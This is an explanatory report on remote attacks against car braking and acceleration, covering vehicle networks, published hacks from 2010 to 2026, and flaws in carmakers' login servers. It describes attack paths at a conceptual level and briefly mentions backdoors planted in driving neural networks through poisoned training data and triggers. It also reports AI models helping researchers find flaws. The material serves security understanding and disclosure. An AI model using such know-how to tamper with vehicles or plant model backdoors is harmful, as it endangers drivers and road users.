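# Backdoors in automotive software and AI, and the remote control of braking and acceleration

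## How software controls a car's brakes and acceleration

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units, and some models have more than a hundred. They run nearly everything from the door locks to the engine. Some can brake the car or make it accelerate without the driver pressing a pedal, which is how cruise control keeps its distance from the car ahead and how a car can stop by itself for a pedestrian. Most new cars also connect to outside networks, which raises the question of whether someone far away could brake the car or speed it up. That person might use a mistake in the software or a backdoor, which is a means of access or a behaviour that somebody has deliberately hidden there. Carmakers are also using trained neural networks for parts of the driving. In these networks, the hidden behaviour could be stored in the learned numbers, which nobody can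 read the way a programmer reads code.

In 2010, researchers with physical access to a car's electronics disabled its brakes and stopped its engine. Follow-up work a year later showed that an attacker could get in without physical access, through Bluetooth or the mobile network. How much control such an attacker could gain depends on how a request to brake or accelerate travels through the car.

### From the pedal to the wheels

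In most cars the brake pedal still pushes fluid through pipes to the wheels. A booster multiplies the force of the driver's foot, but a hard push will still slow the car if the booster fails. The brake control unit sits in the same circuit and has valves and a pump. The pump can build up pressure at the wheels when nobody is touching the pedal. Stability control needs that ability, and later assistance functions use it too. In brake-by-wire cars, a sensor measures how far the driver has pressed the pedal, and electronics control the braking. Early versions kept a mechanical backup, while newer designs rely on duplicate sensors, computers and wiring.

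The request can come from adaptive cruise control. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), the international standard ISO 15622, defines this as cruise control that follows the vehicle ahead at an appropriate distance by controlling the engine or power train and potentially the brake. A radar or camera measures the clearance to that vehicle. The controller divides the clearance by the car's own speed to get a time gap, so a car doing 30 m/s (108 km/h) with 45 metres of clear road has a gap of 1.5 seconds. If the gap falls below the driver's setting, the controller calculates the deceleration needed and sends it to other control units as a message. The powertrain unit reduces the engine's torque or, in an electric car, runs the motor as a generator, which slows the wheels. If this doesn't slow the car enough, the brake unit runs its pump.

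Acceleration is simpler to control than braking, and more of it is electronic. Nearly all new cars have no cable between the accelerator and the engine. Sensors read the pedal's position, and the powertrain unit converts it into a demand for torque. A small motor then opens the throttle valve or, in an electric car, an inverter feeds more current to the drive motor. A request from cruise control arrives as a number in a message and enters the same calculation.

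In an ordinary car, the driver has a physical connection to the brakes but not to the throttle. Some future cars may not have a brake pedal. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a US government proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automated driving.

### The networks inside the car and out of it

Most of these messages travel over a CAN bus, a shared pair of wires on which every connected unit receives every message. Each message starts with a label that gives its type and priority, but the original design does not verify who sent it. From the message alone, a brake unit therefore cannot distinguish a well-formed request to slow down sent by the cruise controller from one sent by a hijacked radio. This mattered little when an attacker had to be inside the car and connect a cable to reach the bus.

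Carmakers usually split the wiring into several buses, with the brakes and engine on one and the touchscreen and radio on another. A gateway controls which messages pass between them. A strict gateway lets the touchscreen receive the car's speed for its display but blocks anything from the touchscreen's bus that resembles a braking request. A lax gateway, or one that an attacker has reprogrammed, passes messages between the buses without filtering them.

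The telematics unit holds the mobile connection to the manufacturer's servers. It carries emergency calls, location and diagnostic data, and the commands that owners send from their phones. It can also carry over-the-air updates, which are new vehicle software sent over a mobile network or Wi-Fi. These updates improve security by letting manufacturers fix flaws quickly. In 2015 Tesla patched its whole Model S fleet overnight after two researchers had reported flaws, where other carmakers would have had to call the cars in to a workshop. But an update can also replace a control unit's programming, including any limits and checks it contains, while a message can only trigger actions that the programming allows. An attacker who could pass off their own software as the manufacturer's would therefore have little need to forge messages.

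### How hard the assistance functions may brake and accelerate

Cruise control is designed for comfort, and its standard, ISO 15622, limits how hard it can brake and accelerate. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) gives the braking limit as 5 m/s² at low speed, falling to 3.5 m/s² as speed rises, and the acceleration limit as 4 m/s², falling to 2 m/s². According to *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), deceleration may increase by an average of at most 2.5 m/s² per second above 20 m/s (72 km/h), and by twice that below 5 m/s. At motorway speed, the car therefore takes about 1.4 seconds to reach the full 3.5 m/s² of braking. These limits may change, since ISO has circulated a draft replacement for the 2018 edition to its members.

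Many cars now combine cruise control with automated steering, and the driver is supposed to keep watching. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers such systems in the countries that apply UN vehicle rules. It requires that braking and acceleration "remain manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic", unless safety calls for harder braking, but its original text sets no numerical limit on either. The manufacturer must convince the approval authority that the system meets this requirement. The driver must be able to override the system at any time, and the system may not assist above the highest speed limit in the country where the car is driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists draft amendments from March 2026.

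Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes hard without the driver when it predicts a collision. UN Regulation 152 sets a minimum for this braking but no maximum. Australia's Department of Infrastructure reproduced the regulation in full in *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) when it consulted on adopting it. An AEB system that detects an imminent collision must demand a deceleration of at least 5.0 m/s², and it must work at least between 10 and 60 km/h for a car ahead. The regulation treats a dry road with good grip as allowing about 9 m/s², so the tyres set the practical maximum. The driver can interrupt the braking with a deliberate action such as flooring the accelerator. The Australian rule has been in force since March 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) summarises a proposal to amend the UN text that would not change the 5.0 m/s² minimum.

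The American rule specifies results instead of a braking force. Under the eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a car must stop short of a stationary car from any speed up to 80 km/h with no help from the driver, and from up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. The system must work from 10 to 145 km/h when the car is closing on another vehicle, and up to 73 km/h for pedestrians. This range is much wider than the UN minimum and includes hard automatic braking at motorway speeds. Manufacturers were to comply by September 2029. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a release of 24 November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 because current systems still struggle at high speed and in poor light. It also asked for evidence on the dangers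 of unexpected braking. The regulator says automatic emergency braking is already standard on almost all light vehicles.

The American standard contains one limit on braking, which applies only in a false-alarm test using a steel plate of the kind road crews lay over a trench. In that test, the car must not brake by 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more beyond what the driver is asking for. The limit is meant to catch sensors that mistake a harmless object for an obstacle. It does not restrict what the system may do when it reports an obstacle.

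The table shows the braking figures as stopping distances from 100 km/h. Each distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which assumes constant deceleration and leaves out the time braking force takes to build up.

| Deceleration | Speed lost each second | Time to stop | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s² (cruise control's ceiling at higher speeds) | 12.6 km/h | 7.9 s | 110 m |
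| 5.0 m/s² (the least a UN-approved AEB system may demand) | 18 km/h | 5.6 s | 77 m |
| 9.0 m/s² (roughly what a dry road allows) | 32.4 km/h | 3.1 s | 43 m |

All these figures describe functions working as designed, not the limits of the brakes themselves. How far they would restrain an attacker depends on which component enforces them. If the cruise controller applies the 3.5 m/s² ceiling before it sends its request, an attacker who can write to the bus directly bypasses the ceiling. If the brake unit applies it, by rejecting any cruise-control request above that level, the attacker has to corrupt the brake unit or disguise the request as an emergency one. I think the disguised request is the greater worry for car designers, because emergency braking is the one function that must be allowed to brake as hard as the road permits, immediately and without waiting for confirmation.

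### Vulnerabilities, backdoors and remote functions

A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can exploit. In July 2025, the security firm PCA Cyber Security disclosed four vulnerabilities in Bluetooth software that OpenSynergy supplies to many carmakers. By combining them, an attacker within Bluetooth range could run code on the infotainment units of several car brands. OpenSynergy had sent out a fix before the disclosure.

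Backdoors are installed deliberately. In 2015, Marc Rogers and Kevin Mahaffey, the two researchers whose findings prompted Tesla's overnight patch, showed that after breaking into a Model S they could install one to keep their access. A supplier's engineer could in principle install one before the car leaves the factory, and someone tampering with training data could put one into a driving model.

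Like a backdoor, a legitimate remote function is built in deliberately, but the manufacturer offers it openly. General Motors' OnStar app, for instance, lets owners locate, unlock and start their cars by phone.

People confuse legitimate remote functions, vulnerabilities and backdoors because they can look identical from outside the car. If a car unlocks on a remote command, an observer cannot tell whether the sender was the owner, a thief exploiting a software flaw or an insider with a secret password. The categories also overlap. Rogers and Mahaffey needed vulnerabilities to plant their backdoor. In 2015 a flaw in the OnStar app let an attacker pose as the owner and use a legitimate function, with no backdoor involved. A careful saboteur would make a backdoor look like an ordinary programming mistake, to have an excuse if someone found it. The code shows what a feature can do, but whether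 it counts as a backdoor depends on who put it there, why, and whom they told, so an investigator also needs evidence from outside the code.

### What an attack has to achieve

Any attack on a car's brakes or accelerator needs a way in, a path from there to the driving functions, a command that the vehicle accepts, and a physical effect. If any of these is missing, the car keeps driving normally.

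An attacker might get into a car's systems through a wireless flaw, a manufacturer's server, a software update or a supplier's part that contains hidden code. These entry points get most of the headlines, but finding one does little to show that an attacker can control the brakes or acceleration. In 2024, researchers found that they could track, unlock and start millions of Kias through a web portal, but they had no path to the driving systems. That path usually runs through the gateway, or around it through a unit connected to both sides.

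Then the command has to pass whatever checks the receiving unit makes. A brake unit may ignore a parking-assistance request at 100 km/h, a request that contradicts its own wheel sensors, or, if the carmaker has added cryptographic codes, a request without a valid one. Even an accepted command may have no effect, because the genuine controller keeps sending messages that contradict the forged ones or the driver overrides it. The 2015 attack on a Jeep Cherokee is famous because it got through all four stages over a mobile network.

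A backdoor in a driving model would shorten this chain considerably, because the model normally sends braking and acceleration requests and the control units already accept them. The attacker would still have to insert the hidden behaviour during training and later place the trigger, the input that activates that behaviour, where the car's sensors will detect it.

"Physical effect" covers several different outcomes. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the others, because different control units with different checks produce them. The mildest outcome is that a parked car won't start. This only requires the unit that authorises the start to withhold authorisation, and some manufacturers sell this function as theft protection. It strands people, and across a whole fleet it could halt a city's deliveries, but no car is moving when it happens.

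Cutting drive power while the car is moving is more dangerous. The car coasts, and the driver can still steer and brake, though possibly with less power assistance. The danger depends mostly on whether there is a hard shoulder to roll onto.

To brake the car, an attacker has to make the brake unit act or make an electric motor slow the wheels. The braking can range from cruise control's gentle slowing to an emergency stop. To accelerate the car, the attacker has to make the powertrain unit deliver unrequested torque. At 2 m/s², the limit for cruise control at higher speeds, the car would gain about 7 km/h every second. A powerful electric car can accelerate several times faster than that from low speed if its software doesn't limit it. In a car with hydraulic brakes, the driver can at least oppose the acceleration by pressing the brake pedal.

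## Wireless attacks that reach the brakes or engine

### From the diagnostic port to a phone call

In 2010, Karl Koscher and ten colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego tested what someone could do to a car by sending messages over its internal wiring. They bought two sedans of the same model. A later summary of their paper, *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2015), dates the cars to the 2009 model year. The researchers tested the control units on a bench, then ran a whole car on jack stands, and finally drove it along a disused runway. On the runway, they plugged a laptop into the car's diagnostic port and sent the laptop commands by radio from a second car driving alongside. The law requires carmakers to provide this kind of interface into the CAN bus (Foster and Koscher, 2015).

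At speeds of up to 40 mph (64 km/h), the group could stop the engine and keep it from restarting. They could also release the brakes, so that the car would not slow down however hard the driver pressed the brake pedal. Another command locked the brakes unevenly. When they sent it to the stationary car, the driver could not move off even with the accelerator fully pressed.

The released brakes matter most here because they show that a hydraulic connection between the pedal and the wheels does not guarantee that the driver can brake. Anti-lock braking requires the brake unit to be able to release pressure from a wheel while the driver is still pressing the pedal. Anyone who controls the unit's valves can therefore prevent the driver from braking, so the pedal is a dependable backup only if the attacker has not tampered with the brake unit.

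The group did this without fully understanding the car. They found many of the commands by sending partly random messages and watching what happened. The carmaker's protocol required control units to reject some dangerous commands while the car was moving, but several units carried them out. The car had two buses, and the team got from the less sensitive one to the one with the brakes and engine by reprogramming the telematics unit, which was connected to both. They also showed that malicious code in that unit could delete itself after a crash, leaving very little evidence.

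An obvious objection was that anyone who can get under the dashboard with a laptop can also cut a brake line, so the laptop is no extra cause for worry.

Stephen Checkoway and colleagues at the same two universities answered this in 2011, in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. They took the same kind of car and looked for ways in that did not involve touching it, or at least not touching it themselves. They found several:

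- a music disc with a doctored file on it, which took over the radio when someone played it
- a diagnostic device of the kind dealers use, which an attacker could infect over the workshop's Wi-Fi so that it infected every car a mechanic plugged it into
- Bluetooth, either through a phone that the owner had already paired or by pairing with the car in secret, which took hours within range
- the mobile connection, by phoning the car.

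Each of these let the researchers send any message they liked on the car's internal network. The phone call was the most serious of the four because it worked at any distance, though the researchers needed the car's phone number. The telematics unit answered calls as part of its emergency service, and flaws in the software that handled those calls let the researchers load their own code.

Checkoway's group used this access to demonstrate a theft and to eavesdrop on the cabin. They did not repeat the runway tests over the phone, and in principle did not need to, because their code could write to the same bus the laptop had used. In February 2015, the American television programme *60 Minutes* showed its reporter Lesley Stahl driving slowly towards a row of traffic cones in an empty car park. As she drove, researchers working with DARPA, the US defence research agency, dialled into the car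 and disabled its brakes.

Neither paper named the manufacturer. *Wired* reported in 2015 that the car was a Chevrolet Impala. It also reported that General Motors heard from the researchers in 2010 and took almost five years to protect all the affected cars. The delay was partly because GM could not yet send over-the-air updates.

### The Jeep Cherokee

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek chose which car to attack through a desk-based survey for the security firm IOActive. They reviewed the ways a signal can enter a car from outside, from tyre-pressure sensors and wireless keys to Bluetooth, and compared how different models connected the parts that receive those signals to the parts that control driving. The 2014 Jeep Cherokee was among the most exposed. They confirmed this in 2015 with an attack on the Jeep that completed all four steps any such attack needs.

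Miller and Valasek got in through the Jeep's touchscreen unit, which had its own connection to the Sprint mobile network. A service on the unit was open to other devices on that network and ran commands without requiring a password, so they could reach a Jeep from another Sprint device anywhere in the United States.

Reaching the driving functions from there took much more work. The touchscreen's main processor could not write to the CAN bus. A second chip in the same unit could, but its firmware had no function for passing on an attacker's messages. The two men wrote new firmware for the chip, which the main processor could install because the chip did not check who had made it. The unit was connected to both of the Jeep's main buses, so the messages did not have to pass through a gateway.

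They then needed commands that the other control units would accept. Some imitated the ordinary messages that units exchange while the car is being driven. Others were diagnostic commands, which are meant to let a mechanic operate a part directly. These are more powerful, but several important units in the Jeep accepted them only when the car was moving slowly.

*Wired* reporter Andy Greenberg drove the Jeep at 70 mph (113 km/h) on a motorway near St Louis while Miller and Valasek sat at a laptop about ten miles away. They turned on the air conditioning, radio and wipers, then disabled the transmission. The engine revved when Greenberg pressed the accelerator, but the car slowed to a crawl on a stretch with no hard shoulder as traffic came up behind it.

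Miller and Valasek cut the Jeep's drive power at motorway speed, and demonstrated the brake attacks later, in a car park. At low speed they could apply the brakes abruptly or disable them, and when they disabled them, the Jeep rolled into a ditch while Greenberg pumped the pedal. They could also shut off the engine at low speed, but they could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse. People often misremember the story as hackers taking over the brakes on the motorway.

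Miller and Valasek had been sharing their findings with Fiat Chrysler for about nine months when *Wired*'s article appeared in July 2015. Days later, Sprint blocked the traffic the attack relied on, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States, sending owners a USB stick with new software. The company called the recall a precaution and said such an attack required extensive technical knowledge, prolonged physical access to a vehicle and a lot of time to write code.

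The conditions the research required are less reassuring than they sound, because Miller and Valasek needed long physical access only to develop the attack, and they did that on a Jeep they had bought. Once developed, the attack would have worked on every car with the same equipment, without physical access to those cars.

A year later they tried to get past the low-speed limits on the same Jeep, this time with a laptop connected to the car by cable. In 2015 the genuine messages had kept contradicting the forged ones, and a unit that receives both may switch the function off. In 2016 they silenced the genuine sender and sent forged messages in its place. They could then turn the steering wheel at speed, apply the brakes and accelerate the car through its cruise control, although the driver could still cancel the acceleration by braking.

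Fiat Chrysler replied that it admired the men's creativity but that they had found no new remote way into its vehicles. The reply was fair, since the recall had closed the old one. Still, the men used the cable to get access that they had already gained once over a mobile network. The 2016 work adds evidence that the low-speed limits of 2015 came from checks in particular control units, and that an attacker with more time could get past at least some of those checks.

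Researchers also remotely operated the brakes of two other cars in those years. In August 2015, Ian Foster, Koscher and others at UC San Diego applied and disabled the brakes of a Chevrolet Corvette, again only at low speed, by sending text messages to a small device that insurers gave drivers to plug into the diagnostic port. The supplier fixed the device with an over-the-air update. In September 2016, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, braked a moving Tesla Model S from 12 miles away. The car first had to join the attackers' Wi-Fi hotspot and open its web browser, so Tesla called the risk to customers very low. Within ten days Tesla had a fix in its cars, which included a check on who had written any new software for the control units.

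The Tesla result is the clearest public demonstration that someone can apply the brakes of a moving passenger car from far away without a cable or any modification to the car.

### The Nissan Leaf and the BYD Shark 6

More recent work on whole cars has gone deep into the touchscreen and its neighbours and has mostly stopped short of the brakes.

In April 2025, the security firm PCAutomotive (now PCA Cyber Security) presented an attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf. The researchers had built a test bench from second-hand Leaf parts. They had to be near the car to enter the infotainment unit over Bluetooth, but could then continue the attack from anywhere through the car's own mobile connection. They could track the car, record conversations in the cabin, and operate the doors, windows, mirrors, lights, horn and wipers. They could also turn the steering wheel, even when the car was moving. They did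 not report control of the brakes or the motor.

The Leaf attack is more serious than control of the doors and mirrors would suggest, because it also reached the steering. Messages from the infotainment side got through to a unit that moves the car, and it is still unclear why that unit accepted them. PCAutomotive first told Nissan about the problem in 2023. Nissan confirmed that the firm had contacted it, declined for security reasons to say what countermeasures it had taken, and said it would keep developing protections.

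The Australian programme *Four Corners* commissioned a 2026 test of a BYD Shark 6, a Chinese-built pickup, and broadcast it that September. Fortify Labs, which did the test, explains in *BYD Shark 6* (2026) that its task was to simulate the access that a manufacturer already has to a connected car, and to show what someone could do with it. It was not trying to find out whether a stranger could break in. The test is easy to misread from a simpler account such as Paganini's (2026) *A BYD Shark 6 Hack Shows the Risks of Connected Cars*, which summed it up as a remote hack that allowed control of the lights and audio and surveillance of the cabin.

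They bought a 2025 Shark 6 with all its updates applied and removed its SIM card so that nothing they did could reach BYD's servers. Using a publicly known technique and physical access to the car, they installed their own software on the touchscreen unit. They could then control that software remotely through a mobile hotspot in the cabin, and it produced most of what the viewers saw. For the lights and wipers, the team instead tapped the CAN bus wiring and connected a small computer to imitate a hijacked control unit. A Russian newspaper report, Российская газета's *Руль в чужих руках* (2026), says the testers controlled the lights while the car was driving.

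BYD agrees with this on the main point. *BYD Australia Answers Four Corners Shark 6 Hacking Claims* (Zurvas, 2026), an article openly hostile to the programme, reports that the company's engineers concluded that controlling the lights and wipers required splicing into the wiring harness. They said nobody could do it remotely and it affected only the car with the spliced wires. They did reproduce the touchscreen flaw. BYD said it was preparing an over-the-air fix and checking whether other models sold in Australia needed one.

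The two sides disagree more about how much the touchscreen flaw matters. BYD points out that the rogue app still needed an occupant's permission to use the microphone or read the car's location. That would stop an app that arrived by accident, but it seems much weaker against someone who has enough time alone with the car to install the app, since that person can also grant the permissions. Fortify Labs declined to publish its method because it feared that people with this kind of access, such as stalkers and abusive partners, would copy it.

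Nothing in the test reached the brakes or the motor. Fortify Labs credit BYD for the separation inside the touchscreen unit, which kept them away from the cameras, but they did not try to gain higher privileges and cannot say how well the separation would have held if they had. The wipers and lights did respond to forged messages, which shows that at least one of the car's buses accepted such messages once an attacker had access to it. Zurvas reports that BYD is assessing whether its internal network needs extra checks on messages.

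The test's relevance to outside attackers depends on whether they could get from the touchscreen to that bus without cutting a wire. Miller and Valasek found a way to do this in the Jeep, but nobody has shown one in the Shark 6. Fortify Labs instead base their case for concern on what a manufacturer, or someone who had taken over its servers, could do with access that already exists.

### Trailer brakes

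In a car, the radio that receives the attacker's signal is separate from the computer that controls the brakes, and most of the attacker's effort goes into getting from one to the other. Some trailer equipment combines the two in a single unit.

Heavier trailers need their own brakes and a controller that applies them in proportion to how hard the towing vehicle is braking. The Australian company Elecbrakes mounts this controller on the trailer, and the driver adjusts it over Bluetooth from a phone or a small remote. *Brake Check* (Element Digital, November 2026), by Patrick Forck and Jeremy McCarthy of an Australian IT firm, reported that any phone or laptop in Bluetooth range could apply the trailer's brakes at any force. The controller required neither a PIN nor pairing.

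Forck found the problem by accident when he was driving without his trailer and noticed that its remote, which he had left on, had connected to somebody else's trailer. This happened most often with the mobile speed-camera trailers that stand beside roads in Tasmania. A connection can therefore form in the time it takes to drive past, which suggests that Bluetooth's short range does not necessarily prevent an attack on the road. Forck and McCarthy say that the attack works at highway speed. They ran all their tests on their own equipment, on private property or in a closed setup.

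An attacker here skips most of the steps that made the Jeep attack so laborious. The part that receives the radio signal also applies the brakes, so there is no gateway to cross and no second chip to reprogram. The attacker does not gain control of the towing car's own brakes or engine. But a trailer of several tonnes that brakes on its own drags on the car, and if its wheels lock, they lose their sideways grip and the trailer can swing out. *Elecbrakes Updates EB2, VM1, ELBC2000* (gHale, 2026) summarises the advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which covers three flaws and rates the severity of two of them at 9.6 out of 10. An attacker could also alter the controller's software or disable the trailer's brake lights.

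Elecbrakes has fixed the flaw in the two models it now sells, the EB2 and the VM1. Forck and McCarthy reported it on 18 May 2026, and the company released new firmware on 6 July. Owners have to start the update themselves in the app. The previous remote no longer works after the update, so Elecbrakes replaces it for free.

The older ELBC 2000 has the same flaw and no fix. On 20 November, gHale reported that Elecbrakes was still working out what to do about it. Three days later, the company told customers that this model cannot receive the update and that they should keep their phone or remote actively connected whenever the controller is in use (Elecbrakes, 2026). Protection therefore depends on the driver remembering to do this on every trip. Elecbrakes says it knows of no attack, damage or injury involving the flaw.

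Trailers behind heavy lorries have a related weakness. Their brake equipment exchanges data over its power wires, which can pick up radio signals from outside. IOActive (2022) reported that testers had sent messages into this wiring from up to 12 feet (3.7 metres) away, that equipment from every trailer and tractor brake supplier was affected, and that tankers and three-trailer road trains were the most susceptible. Fleet Maintenance's *White hat hacker shuts down trailer's ABS* describes a demonstration in which a researcher named Gardiner used this method to reset a trailer's anti-lock brake controller repeatedly. He estimated that the equipment cost about $300. If each reset lets out some air, the brakes could eventually stop working. Gardiner also raised a milder and perhaps likelier consequence, that a false fault warning persuades a driver to pull over.

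### What AI changes in the cost of finding flaws

Forck and McCarthy work in infrastructure, cloud systems and security. Neither develops Android apps, and they say neither could have read the controller's phone app after they converted it back into low-level code. They asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which of the controller's functions the app could reach over Bluetooth, what the commands looked like and where the authentication was. Claude mapped the controller's whole Bluetooth interface, which had no authentication.

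Forck and McCarthy were not specialists in Android software, but with help they found the flaw. Before, someone suspicious of a trailer brake would have had to hire a specialist, spend months becoming one, or let it go, as I would guess most people did. The help had a limited role, since a person noticed that something was wrong, owned the trailer, and tested the result on real brakes. The flaw was also simple, and a specialist would probably have found it unaided.

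Fiat Chrysler's statement about the Jeep lists three things that used to make these attacks difficult: extensive knowledge, long access to a vehicle, and time. AI reduces the knowledge and time needed. It does less to reduce the need for a vehicle, since someone still has to try the commands on real hardware, but test hardware was never the hardest thing to get. PCAutomotive used second-hand parts, and Forck already had the trailer.

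AI is also speeding up another slow part of the work, which is finding out what the messages on a car's CAN buses mean. Each carmaker assigns its own meanings, so researchers have to decode the messages when they start on a new model. Falch, in *CAN Bus Reverse Engineering with AI [Claude Code]*, describes giving this task to Claude Code, a version of the model that runs programs and tests its own guesses. It identified several signals, and Falch says that it works extremely well. His company sells the interface he used, so he has a reason to be enthusiastic, and forging a signal that a brake unit will accept takes more than recognising one. Still, an attack like the one on the Jeep consists largely of this kind of work, repeated over several chips and several months, so the savings could be larger than they were for a trailer controller.

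If finding flaws takes less work, people will look for them in products that were not worth the effort before. Popular cars have always attracted researchers, but a brake controller sold mainly in Australia and New Zealand had not attracted them before. There must be many accessories like it, made by companies with few or no security staff. Manufacturers can use the same AI models to check their own products before selling them, and they have an advantage over outsiders because they have the source code.

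Repairs have not sped up to match, so for this kind of product they now take up most of the time between someone finding a flaw and the last vulnerable unit leaving the road. Element Digital say that coordinating the disclosure took considerably longer than the research. The fix took seven weeks, the public advisory took six months, and some of the controllers on the road will never get the update.

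### The demonstrations compared

| Case | Attacker's distance | Prior access to the target | Moving or parked | Effect on braking or drive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 sedan, 2010 study | Commands by radio from a car alongside | Laptop in the diagnostic port | Both, up to 64 km/h | Brakes disabled or locked unevenly; engine stopped |
| Same model, 2011 study and 2015 broadcast | Any, by phone call | None | Moving slowly in the broadcast | Brakes disabled |
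| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Any, over the US mobile network | None | Motorway speed | Drive power cut; no effect on the brakes |
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Any, over the US mobile network | None | Low speed | Brakes applied or disabled; engine stopped |
| Chevrolet Corvette, 2015 | Any, by text message | Insurer's device already in the diagnostic port | Low speed | Brakes applied or disabled |
| Jeep Cherokee, 2016 | Inside the car | Laptop connected by cable | Moving | Brakes applied; acceleration through cruise control |
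| Tesla Model S, 2016 | 12 miles | None, but the car had to join a hostile Wi-Fi hotspot and use its browser | Moving | Brakes applied |
| Nissan Leaf, 2025 | Bluetooth range at first, then any | None | Both | None reported; steering affected |
| BYD Shark 6, 2026 | Any for the touchscreen; inside the car for lights and wipers | Software installed by hand; spliced wiring for lights and wipers | Moving, according to one press report | None |
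| Heavy-lorry trailers, 2022 and later | Up to 3.7 metres | None | Not stated | Anti-lock controller reset; possible loss of air pressure |
| Elecbrakes trailer controllers, 2026 | Bluetooth range | None | Moving, according to the finders | Trailer brakes applied at any force |

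## Weak access control in manufacturers' servers and apps

A connected car carries out commands from the manufacturer's server by design. Someone who can pose as the car's owner, or as one of the manufacturer's employees, may therefore not need a flaw in the car itself, whereas Miller and Valasek had to find flaws in the Jeep.

### From the phone to the door lock

When an owner taps "unlock" in the manufacturer's app, the phone usually sends a request over the internet to the manufacturer's server rather than directly to the car. The request identifies the car, often by its vehicle identification number (VIN), and includes a token, a string of characters that the server issued when the owner logged in. The server checks the request and forwards the command over the mobile network to the car's telematics unit. That unit sends a message over the car's internal network, and the control unit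 for the doors opens the locks.

The server's check has two parts. Authentication establishes who is asking, in this case whether the token belongs to a customer who has logged in. Authorisation establishes what that customer may command, such as whether the account is linked to this car. If a server authenticates customers but doesn't check which cars they may control, any customer can unlock any car by entering its VIN, which on many cars is legible through the windscreen. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) describes a related weakness in carmakers' apps, which often tie a command only to the VIN, without further encryption, so an eavesdropper could record the command and send it again.

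At best, the car's telematics unit confirms that a command came from the manufacturer's server. It has no independent record of who the customers are, so it can't distinguish a command that the server should have refused from a legitimate one.

One server may also handle every connected car a company has sold in a region. A flaw in the server's checks can therefore let an attacker open all of those cars from a distance, whereas a thief who copies a key can open only one. The data the cars send back is also concentrated in one place. gHale (2026), in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*, recalls that a flaw in one cloud service left data from around 800,000 Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Skoda electric cars open to anyone on the internet for several months. The data included precise locations and the owners' home addresses.

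### Two carmakers' login servers

In November 2026, Shubham Shah and Sam Curry, who look for flaws in companies' websites and report them, described in *Hacking Two Automakers* how they had taken over the servers that handled customer logins for two carmakers, which asked not to be named. They had already found ways to send remote commands to cars from ten brands, including Honda, Ford, Porsche and Kia, but never to cars from these two companies.

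Both carmakers used ForgeRock, a commercial login software package. Besides the customer login pages, ForgeRock has an administrative side that stores customer records and can run programs. Its maker advises companies to remove or protect the most powerful administrative tools. The carmakers had left the administrative side reachable from the internet, behind a filter that blocked suspicious requests. Shah and Curry got past the filter and ran their own code on the servers.

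They could then create a valid login session for any customer account on those servers. If the account had a connected car, they could do whatever the owner's app could: see the car's location and condition, lock and unlock it, and start and stop the engine.

The failure was in authentication. The carmakers had kept authorisation separate, so the app had to exchange the login session for another set of tokens before it could command a car. But that exchange relied on the login server to identify the customer, so an attacker who controlled the server would receive the tokens too, and could control the car even if the authorisation check worked correctly.

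In a separate account, *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, Shah (2026) focuses on one carmaker's Australian systems and describes some plainer authorisation failures. An internal tool for managing customers and cars was on the public internet, and many of its functions required only access keys that anyone could read in the code of its login page. Shah could use a number plate to find the owner's account and add himself as a second user. He could not use the tool to send commands to a car, and he and Curry spent two more weeks on the login system before they could do that.

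Shah suspects that the carmaker knew how risky it was to expose the login system, because it had put so much work into the filter. That is a guess, but it fits the evidence. Keeping the system off the internet would have stopped dangerous requests from reaching it, without relying on a filter to recognise every one.

Neither account gives the number of cars exposed. The Tom's Hardware headline, *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*, is sweeping, and the title of Shah's article is nearly as broad. The servers held accounts from several regions, so it is reasonable to infer that cars outside the United States were also vulnerable, but Shah and Curry tested the whole attack only on American accounts and cars.

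Both carmakers fixed the flaw within about two hours of the report and replaced the affected credentials. A company can repair a server much faster than a car or a trailer controller, because it controls the server and no owner has to install anything. However quickly a flaw is repaired, someone else could have found it before the report without reporting it.

### Subaru's employee portal

Two years earlier, the same two researchers had found a flaw in Starlink, Subaru's service for connected cars. Curry writes in *Hacking Subaru* that he had bought his mother a 2023 Impreza on the condition that she let him try to hack it. He began with the customer app, but its authorisation checks worked well, and he could not make it send a command to a car that wasn't linked to his account.

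He and Shah then looked for websites that Subaru had built for its own staff, and found an administration portal. Its password-reset function let anyone set a new password for an employee's account without proving they were that employee. The portal also asked for a second proof of identity, but enforced this only in the user's browser, not on the server. The researchers soon logged in as a Subaru employee.

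That employee's account gave access to practically every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. Anyone who controlled the account could find a car from the owner's surname and postcode, or from the number plate, and then unlock it, start it, stop it or locate it. The portal also held a year of location history for each car, accurate to within five metres. The history for Curry's mother's Impreza contained about 1,600 points.

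To check whether a hidden safeguard would stop a real attack, they asked a friend if they could try it on her car. She sent them her number plate. They added themselves to her account as authorised users, waited a few minutes and sent the unlock command, and the car unlocked. She received no message about the new user or the command.

Curry reported the flaw shortly before midnight on 20 November 2024, and Subaru had fixed it by 4 p.m. the next day. He says nobody exploited it maliciously.

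Subaru had protected the customer app much better than the portal, although an app account could command only its own cars and a single portal account could command all of them. Curry doubts that fixing individual flaws is enough. He argues that carmakers' employees need wide access for their ordinary work, so an employee in Texas can look up a customer in California without setting off an alarm. Tighter authorisation would still help. A call-centre worker may need to unlock a car for a stranded customer, but the server could require the customer's approval first, or at least notify them.

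### The Texas immobilisers

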